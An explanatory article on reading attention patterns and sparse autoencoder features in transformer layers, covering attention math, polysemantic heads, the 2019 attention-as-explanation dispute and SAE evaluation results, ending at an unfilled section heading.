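# Reading Attention Patterns and Sparse Autoencoder Features Together in One Layer

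## What an attention layer computes and what a sparse autoencoder finds in it

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) by passing one vector per token through a stack of layers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such predictions by the computation inside the model. Researchers in this field often examine a single layer in two ways. They record where its attention heads attended, meaning which earlier tokens each head copied information from. They also record which features were active. A feature is a direction in the layer's vectors that a separately trained network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to pick out.

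Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a case where the attention pattern and the sparse autoencoder features seem to agree. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". A fairly small set of heads attended to the tokens of option B, and features that the researchers labelled "correct answer" were active on those tokens.

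To show that the model answered "B" because it recognised 1945 as correct and attended to it, someone has to change the heads or features involved and see whether the answer changes too. The two observations alone would look the same if the heads had copied something with no bearing on the letter, or if "correct answer" features became active wherever a text contains a right answer, whether or not any later layer used them. Kamath and colleagues tested the "correct answer" features by weakening them on option B and adding them to a wrong option. Designing such a test, or interpreting its result, takes some knowledge of what the layer computes.

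### One attention layer, step by step

Most current work describes attention the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. At every token position $i$ the model keeps a vector $x_i$, the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models (768 in GPT-2 small) and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

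An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head has its own learned matrices, and three of them turn residual vectors into much shorter ones:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The index $i$ is the query position, which receives information, and $j$ is the key position, which the head may attend to. In a model that generates text from left to right, $j$ can be $i$ or any earlier position.

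The head then computes an attention score for each pair of positions, the dot product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

(Implementations usually divide by the square root of the query's length as well, a constant that one can absorb into $W_Q$.) The score can be any number, positive or negative. A softmax turns the scores for one query position into weights:

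$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(s_{ij'})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. They are never negative and sum to one over the key positions, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it.

With the weights in hand, the head averages the values, and its fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, maps the short result back to the full length of the residual stream. The layer adds up what all its heads have produced:

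$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h z_i^h$$

For the last step, textbooks usually stack the $z$ vectors of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. The sum is slower to compute but easier to reason about, because it gives each head its own term in the layer's output.

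Putting the steps together, one head's output at position $i$ is

$$W_O z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j$$

The query and key matrices affect a head's output only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which appears in $A_{ij}$, and the value and output matrices only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. A head therefore splits into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes given where it attends.

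This split causes observable errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that had learned phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the probability of words that tend to follow "keep" at some distance. Because the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", a head that makes "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at" also makes the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They found these errors often and call them bugs.

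Later formulas rely most on linearity. With the pattern $A$ held fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors, so doubling one value vector doubles its contribution to the output and leaves the others unchanged. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model runs twice, first to record the attention patterns and then using those recorded patterns whatever else changes. Researchers call this freezing the attention patterns.

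Freezing the attention pattern lets us calculate exactly how much each source token supplied to a head's output, but it doesn't explain why the weights were what they were. Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three key positions, and the values there, measured along some direction of interest, are 3, 1 and 2. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head's output along that direction is about 2.42, of which the first position supplies 2.00. Doubling the first value adds another 2.00, for a total of about 4.42. Doubling the first *score*, from 2 to 4, raises the first weight to 0.94 and shrinks the other two, so the output rises only to 2.89, and that change can't be attributed to any single position. In a real model, the values and weights are also not independent, since the residual vector $x_j$ determines both the value and the key at position $j$.

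Most real models rescale the residual vector before it enters the layer (layer normalisation). Elhage and colleagues leave this out of the formulas, along with constant bias terms. To get exact sums, one has to freeze the scaling factor too. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the score depends on the two tokens' positions as well as their residual vectors, but the OV side stays linear.

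### Why single neurons and heads are hard to interpret

Heads and neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things, so a head's weight and output, as given by the formulas above, are usually not enough to explain what it is doing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher who sees it active learns little about the text.

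Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) give the most systematic count of heads with multiple unrelated roles, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they inspected by hand the ten SAE features that the head contributes to most and checked whether the ten had anything in common. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. The exact percentage is unreliable because it depends on human judgement and on which features their SAEs learned, but it seems safe to conclude that this is true of the large majority of heads in this model.

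The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. If the network assigns features to these directions, an active feature also produces a small value along the directions of other features, as if they were weakly active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this interference in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they showed when it is worth tolerating. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, the network stored more of them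 despite some interference, because features that are rarely active at the same time rarely interfere with each other. A neuron in such a network helps represent many features, so it appears to respond to unrelated things.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that an attention layer carries out many small attention operations, called units, and that one head can hold several units while one unit can be spread over several heads. They trained a replacement for the attention layer with thousands of very narrow heads, only a few of which are active on any token. About a quarter of the units it learned were spread over multiple original heads. One of these units makes the word "you" more likely where an earlier passage suggests that it comes next, and two of the original heads contribute almost equally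 to it. Looking at either head alone would show only about half of the operation, mixed with whatever else that head does.

Polysemantic parts can also arise without superposition, as a simple example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because this loss is lower, training will produce the mixed neuron, even though no features are in superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which noise or regularisation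 during training produces polysemantic neurons by accident.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that a head that is hard to interpret may be polysemantic or part of a distributed circuit, or that the analyst may have chosen the wrong decomposition. Its experiments used transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models represented these factors in orthogonal parts of the residual stream, but the heads did not need to divide the work by factor. Training determined only the heads' combined contribution for each factor. This is expected because later layers receive the sum of the heads' outputs, and many divisions of the work give the same sum.

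### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE is an attempt to find better units than neurons or heads. It takes an activation vector $a$ from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. (Which vector of an attention layer to use is a choice with consequences of its own.) The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f(a) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

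ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature and works as a detector, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong a match must be before the feature counts as active at all. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$a = \sum_m f_m(a)\, d_m + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(a)$$

Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ (a column of the decoder matrix), $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce.

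There are many more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. With that many directions, one could write the same vector as a sum in infinitely many ways, and sparsity narrows the choice. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from only a few features. If the model stores sparse features in superposition, this penalty gives the SAE a chance of recovering them.

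SAE designs have changed since 2023, when Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the feature activations, which also weakens activations that should be strong. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, uses a variant called JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it passes a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. These SAEs are trained with a penalty on the number of active features. Another variant, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model is thought to represent. The more common term for a learned direction is "feature", but the distinction is still worth remembering.

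The decoder equation is exact for every activation and every SAE, however badly trained, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. The terms adding up is therefore no evidence that they are the right ones. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a linear function of $a$, so one can split it into shares just as one splits a head's output. The ReLU is not linear, and it outputs zero for any feature below its threshold, however close.

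### Logits, contributions and correlations

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token. To measure how strongly the model favours one answer over another, researchers use the logit difference:

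$$m = \text{logit}(\text{"B"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"A"})$$

Since the denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens, $m$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 makes "B" about 7.4 times as probable as "A". The main advantage of $m$ is that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. But it compares only the two chosen answers, and it can grow because the logit for "B" rose or because the logit for "A" fell.

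With a measure in hand, it becomes possible to say what "produced the answer" means. Let $c$ be a head's output or a feature's activation, and let $\tilde{c}$ be some other value for it, such as zero. The causal contribution of $c$ on a prompt $p$, under the intervention that replaces $c$ with $\tilde{c}$, is the resulting change in output:

$$\Delta = m(p) - m(p;\, c \leftarrow \tilde{c})$$

A pattern is correlated with the output if the two vary together across prompts. For example, "correct answer" features might be strong on every prompt that Haiku gets right and weak on every prompt that it gets wrong, even though $\Delta$ is zero on all of them. This would happen if some earlier computation drove both the features and the answer along separate paths.

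Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. They use refusal as an example. If some activations differ between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it complies with, one may say that refusal is decodable from the layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. They argue that neither result is enough to call this *the* refusal mechanism. On their account, an SAE alone supports only claims about what is decodable, and so does a feature's label, which predicts when the feature will be active but not its effects.

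The question about Haiku's "B" concerns one prompt. It belongs on the top rung of Joshi and colleagues' ladder, which covers whether changing one variable would have changed another for a given input. Such questions are easier to answer for a neural network than for a patient or an economy, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt and edit only one activation. The second run shows what that edit does on that prompt, but not whether editing another component would have done the same or what the edit would do on other prompts.

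A causal contribution is always relative to a particular intervention, so a report that leaves the intervention out is hard to assess. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that papers should also list the assumptions behind each causal claim, test at least one of them, and state how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. The formulas in this section divide a layer's output into exact shares, by head and by source token. A share can differ from a causal contribution, because later layers compute their own results from the residual stream and may respond when the share is removed. Treating the two as the same is therefore an assumption, and one that is easy to make without noticing.

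## What an attention pattern shows and what it leaves out

An attention pattern is a table of weights with one row per query position and one column per key position. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map in which darker cells mean larger weights. In a left-to-right model, the cells above the diagonal are empty. Each row sums to one, but column sums vary widely. A token that many later tokens attend to has a dark column, while a token that receives little attention has a nearly blank one.

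For long texts the table becomes unwieldy, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about half a million cells per head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, which Anthropic published in May 2026, that displays the text instead. The tool colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any key position, and hovering over a token shows where its attention went. A keystroke switches the colouring to the largest weight each token receives. This makes sharply focused attention easy to find, but a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has a maximum weight of only 0.1, so it stays pale even if the head is doing something useful there.

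An attention pattern gives the exact proportions in which a head mixes its value vectors, but not the length or content of those vectors. It also doesn't show why the head attends to those positions. Each weight comes from a score, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score is a single number that conceals how the two tokens interact.

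### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is a sum of weighted vectors, so a position with a large weight and a very short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each term in the sum:

$$c_{ij} = \left\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \right\rVert = A_{ij} \left\lVert W_O W_V\, x_j \right\rVert$$

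Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.7 and a noun a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors, which include the bias of the value transformation, have lengths 0.5 and 3. The comma then contributes a vector of length 0.35 and the noun one of length 0.6, so the noun's contribution is larger even though the heat map shows a higher weight for the comma.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input has a special marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that these markers, along with commas and periods, receive large weights, but that changing the weights on the separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing to retrieve, since the weights have to sum to one and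 a head can't set them all to zero.

Vector lengths support this guess. Kobayashi and colleagues found that markers and punctuation generally contributed little, because attention weight and the length of the transformed vector tended to cancel out. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. For a typical head, the length varied by about 22% around its mean, so accounting for it matters much more for separators than for ordinary words.

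They also found that rarer words had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length), while frequency had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). Without markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through the OV circuit, which a heat map can't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the norms also matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

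The norm is also an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two contributions of equal length that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses. The norm is a better measure than the attention weight of how much a position adds to a head's output, but it doesn't show how much the position matters for a particular answer.

### Attention to the first token

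Language models that generate text from left to right tend to put a lot of attention on the first token of the input, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures it by the share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of all attention.

The sink does not depend on a special token at the start. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that when the beginning-of-sequence token is removed, models still form a sink on the first token within two transformer blocks, whatever that token is. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces part of the process to the first attention layer, which marks the first token, and a small set of neurons, which then make its residual vector very long. When the input repeats one word many times, such as "the",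 the same neurons respond to the repeats, which then draw about as much attention in the intermediate layers as a normal first token. A large attention weight on "the" in such a text is therefore unrelated to the word's meaning.

The first token's long residual vector is probably not the whole cause of attention sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares ordinary GPT-2 models with versions that have no layer normalisation. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, while in the version without normalisation it stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer. The results suggest that some bias towards the first token can survive without the jump. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models learn sinks because they prevent over-mixing, in which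 repeated averaging across layers blends the tokens' representations together.

Readers of an attention pattern often want to leave out the first token, but they should not rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "1945" and 0.02 to everything else, rescaling turns the 0.08 into 0.80 and makes a nearly idle head seem to concentrate on the date. The norm of the first token's value vector is also worth checking before calling the head idle. A long residual vector need not give a long value vector, because layer normalisation rescales it first, and the cancellation that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT may not hold for every head in another model.

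### Tokens that carry information from elsewhere

After the first layer, the residual stream at a position contains whatever earlier heads have copied there, as well as information about the word itself. A large attention weight on a word may therefore reflect this copied information, though people tend to read it as attention to the word. In one text that Luger and colleagues examined, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. It did so because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, which a reader couldn't have guessed from the tokens alone.

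You can't tell from the weight or the norm where such information came from. This is hardly a problem in a one-layer model, because each residual vector still holds only its own token's embedding and perhaps its position. The problem is harder to avoid in deeper layers, and it was central to a dispute that began in 2019.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, papers on language processing routinely used attention heat maps to explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the maps really do explain them. In the main design, a recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM) produced one vector per word, a single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction. None of the models tested was a transformer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, answering questions and deciding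 whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a word, and with the change in output when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They suspected that these low correlations came from the model's recurrent network, since each of its vectors can depend on every word in the text. When they replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

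They also changed the attention weights while holding everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but moving that attention to "was" gave essentially the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. An optimiser often found very different weights that changed the output by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. One exception was in hospital records, where a few words are enough to identify a diabetic patient. When the model predicted diabetes, moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

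In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. This is an easier test because it leaves aside whether those vectors still correspond to particular words. In classifiers with five or ten possible answers, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again.

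Serrano and Smith found that removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But in 84% to 90% of cases, across four datasets, neither removal changed the classifier's decision, which is surprising because these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. They then removed vectors one after another, starting with the one with the largest weight, until the decision changed. Removing vectors in order of gradient instead often took fewer removals. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

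Serrano and Smith's most useful comparison for reading a modern model is between encoders. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder let each word draw only on its close neighbours than when it was recurrent, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. They concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a decision over many positions, so the weight at one position doesn't correspond neatly to the word there. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this conclusion. It repeats the removal test on an ordinary LSTM and gets a similar result, then modifies the LSTM so that its vectors differ more between positions. In the modified models, the attention ranking was a better guide to importance, and shuffling the weights changed the outputs much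 more.

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text. A typical film review gave them perhaps 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve, so alternative weights were likely to exist. They had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

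Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, forcing the weights to be uniform lowered the F1 score (maximum 1) only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped both as test cases. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a good deal between runs, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.

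Next they trained a whole model to reproduce the original predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This worked, though the resulting weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The result therefore supports a weaker form of the claim that quite different attention can accompany the same predictions.

The last experiment tested whether the original weights carried information that the alternatives lacked. They trained a small network that sees each word in isolation and gave it a fixed set of attention weights for each text. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from the original LSTM and 0.700 with weights from the adversarial model. Results were similar on most of the other data, but on records of anaemia patients the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. Trained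 attention usually seems to carry real information about which words matter. This is compatible with Jain and Wallace's point that a particular heat map need not be the reason for a particular prediction.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people, and a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other.

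Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could recognize errors from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. So neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. They also think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

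The attention pattern from the multiple-choice question about World War II is very plausible because it closely resembles how a person would explain the answer. Readers may therefore be tempted to skip testing whether the model needed that attention.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that all three papers from 2019 were concerned with a narrow kind of explanation, identifying the input tokens most responsible for a prediction. It argues that researchers with that goal should use methods designed for it, such as gradients or deletion. This seems right, but attention patterns are still useful for studying how information moved between positions, because they are part of that computation.

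### What removing heads has added

Later work increasingly intervened on whole heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this research in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and find that some heads have specialised functions, but that there is also a great deal of redundancy. For example, removing heads that continue repeated sequences impairs a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Yet they report that one can remove 70% to 90% of BERT's heads with little loss. They also report that some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

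These figures need some caution because the review is unreliable on some earlier papers. For instance, it credits Serrano and Smith with correlations across BERT's heads that their paper does not contain. Whatever the exact percentages, how easily a person can read a head's pattern is a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head.

A head's output can be a better guide than its attention pattern to where to intervene. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who labelled heads by the words that best account for their outputs. Suppressing 32 heads that this method linked to toxicity reduced toxic text by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. However, other heads may compensate for a removed head, and removing a head that does several things disrupts all of them.

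### One head, three behaviours

A researcher who studies a head on one kind of text may miss its other behaviours. Luger and colleagues found a clear example in a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work on how the model predicts line breaks had identified this head. At a newline, it attends to the previous newline, which helps the model compute the width of the current line.

When they looked at the head on a broad sample of text in HeadVis, they saw two more behaviours. Haiku's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776" for 1776, and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". These two behaviours and the earlier one accounted for most of the examples they saw.

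Tokens that look different to a person may produce similar vectors in the head, so the three behaviours might be one. To check, Luger and colleagues selected the pairs of query and key tokens for which the head's weighted output was longest, the measure Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) separately to the query vectors, key vectors and outputs for these pairs. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, which makes it possible to plot vectors with many dimensions in two or three. They coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, which PCA did not use. In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters.

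This made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat PCA as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. Two groups can be far apart in a direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the attention score, and groups that overlap in the plot can be distinct in dimensions that PCA left out. A more direct test would be to split the head into three heads, each with one behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has done this yet for the line-width head.

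A head can also be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write to many directions, and later layers can distinguish its jobs using only its output. A neuron writes to only one direction, so if it does several jobs, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues have not determined which kind of polysemanticity this head has.

When the researchers varied the year in an otherwise fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff. It did not show in the attention patterns or in an analysis of the features behind individual attention scores, which were both consistent with a head that handles every year from 1000 to 1999. The dates in the World War II question, 1776, 1945 and 1865, all fall before 1986, so studying the head on that prompt would not have revealed the cutoff either.

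## Learning features from one attention layer

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on attention layers to split the mixed outputs of attention heads into separate features. They first choose which vector to train on, and this choice affects whether they can tell the heads apart afterwards.

### Where to attach the autoencoder

Kissane and colleagues concatenated the outputs of all heads in a layer and trained their SAEs on the combined vector, before the output matrix is applied. Each of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces a vector $z$ of 64 numbers, so the combined vector has 768 entries. Entries 1 to 64 always come from one head, entries 65 to 128 from the next, and so on. A feature direction learned from these vectors therefore divides into twelve slices, one per head, and a head whose slice is close to zero contributes little to the feature.

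This layout is lost after the output matrix, because the layer adds the heads' contributions together. If two heads contribute 3 and 5 along some direction of the residual stream, the layer's output in that direction is 8, the same as if they had contributed 6 and 2. An SAE trained on the layer's output gets the same number in both cases. One can still recompute each head's share on a particular prompt, but a feature's direction alone doesn't show which heads the feature depends on.

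The advantage of training after the output matrix is that the feature directions are already in the coordinates that later layers read. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features at both places, since the two vectors differ only by a linear map. But the features may not match exactly, because SAE training minimises squared error and the output matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. An SAE trained before the matrix could therefore use features to represent differences that barely reach the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, note that Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, uses the vector before the matrix. Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1, uses the one after it.

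One could also train a separate SAE on each head. It would then be clear which head each feature belongs to, but a feature that several heads write together would be split into fragments across their SAEs. Kissane and colleagues combined the heads to avoid this.

An SAE on the residual stream before the layer describes what the heads read. An SAE on the residual stream after the layer finds features in everything written so far, so an active feature may have been present before the layer ran. This makes it useful for studying what information is available at a position, but much less useful for studying what this layer added. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP (the part of each layer that processes every position separately). They cover four depths of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so researchers can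 compare the sites within a single model.

### L0 and loss recovered

Two numbers usually describe the quality of an SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on an input:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_a\left[\,\text{number of } m \text{ with } f_m(a) > 0\,\right]$$

To compute the loss recovered, one replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the reconstruction error, and measures how much worse the model predicts text:

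$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average cross-entropy loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%.

Percentages of loss recovered are hard to compare across layers because the denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing the layer, which can vary widely. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.1. The SAE recovers 80% if zeroing the layer raises the loss to 3.5, but 98% if zeroing raises it to 8.0, even though the SAE adds 0.1 to the loss in both cases.

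A high loss-recovered score also means little without a low L0. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues recovered over 99% of the loss by keeping only the 39.1% of directions (about 1,600 of 4,096) along which the attention output varies most. These directions come from ordinary linear algebra, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to be meaningful. It is harder to recover most of the loss with perhaps twenty active features that people can understand.

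### Results from 2024 on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B

Kissane and colleagues evaluated one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small and one for a single layer of Gemma-2B. To judge interpretability, they sampled 30 live features (those that activate on at least some text) from each layer and inspected them by hand. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most, texts that activated it at other levels, and the tokens whose logits it raised.

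| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| Layer 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| Layer 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| Layer 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| Layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| Layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| Layer 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| Layer 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| Layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| Layer 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| Layer 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
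| Layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

With only 30 features per layer, small differences in the last column aren't meaningful. For 18 interpretable features out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The difference between layers 2 and 8 is probably real, but the difference between layers 9 and 10 could easily be chance. The SAE for Gemma-2B used more than four times as many active features as any SAE for GPT-2 small and still recovered slightly less of the loss. With results from only one Gemma-2B layer, we can't tell whether attention in larger models is harder to decompose or this SAE was just a poor one. A more basic reason for caution is that SAEs can find interpretable-looking features even in untrained models.

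### What the features respond to

Kissane and colleagues found three families of features in every model they studied. Induction features predict that a sequence from earlier in the text will repeat. For example, when a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", one feature in a small two-layer model activates on the second "black" and makes "board" more likely to come next. The researchers found hundreds of such features, each for a different next token. Local context features track something about the current sentence, such as whether it is a question, and long-range context features track something about the whole text, such as whether it is about pets.

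All three families depend on information from earlier tokens, as expected of an attention layer. So do some smaller families in GPT-2 small, such as features that continue a count (predicting "17" after "aged 16 to") and features that detect repeated tokens. Features were mostly about syntax and single words in layers 0 to 3, became more abstract in the middle layers, and became less abstract again near the end.

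They examined the "board" feature in the most detail. They wrote a simple rule that detects whether a text fits the pattern, and compared it with the feature's activations. Strong activations almost always fitted the rule, although some weak ones didn't. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied and the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was not a sensible prediction at any of them, often because an earlier passage suggested a different token more strongly. The feature was therefore better than their rule at identifying where "board" was a sensible prediction.

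### Dead features in newer SAEs

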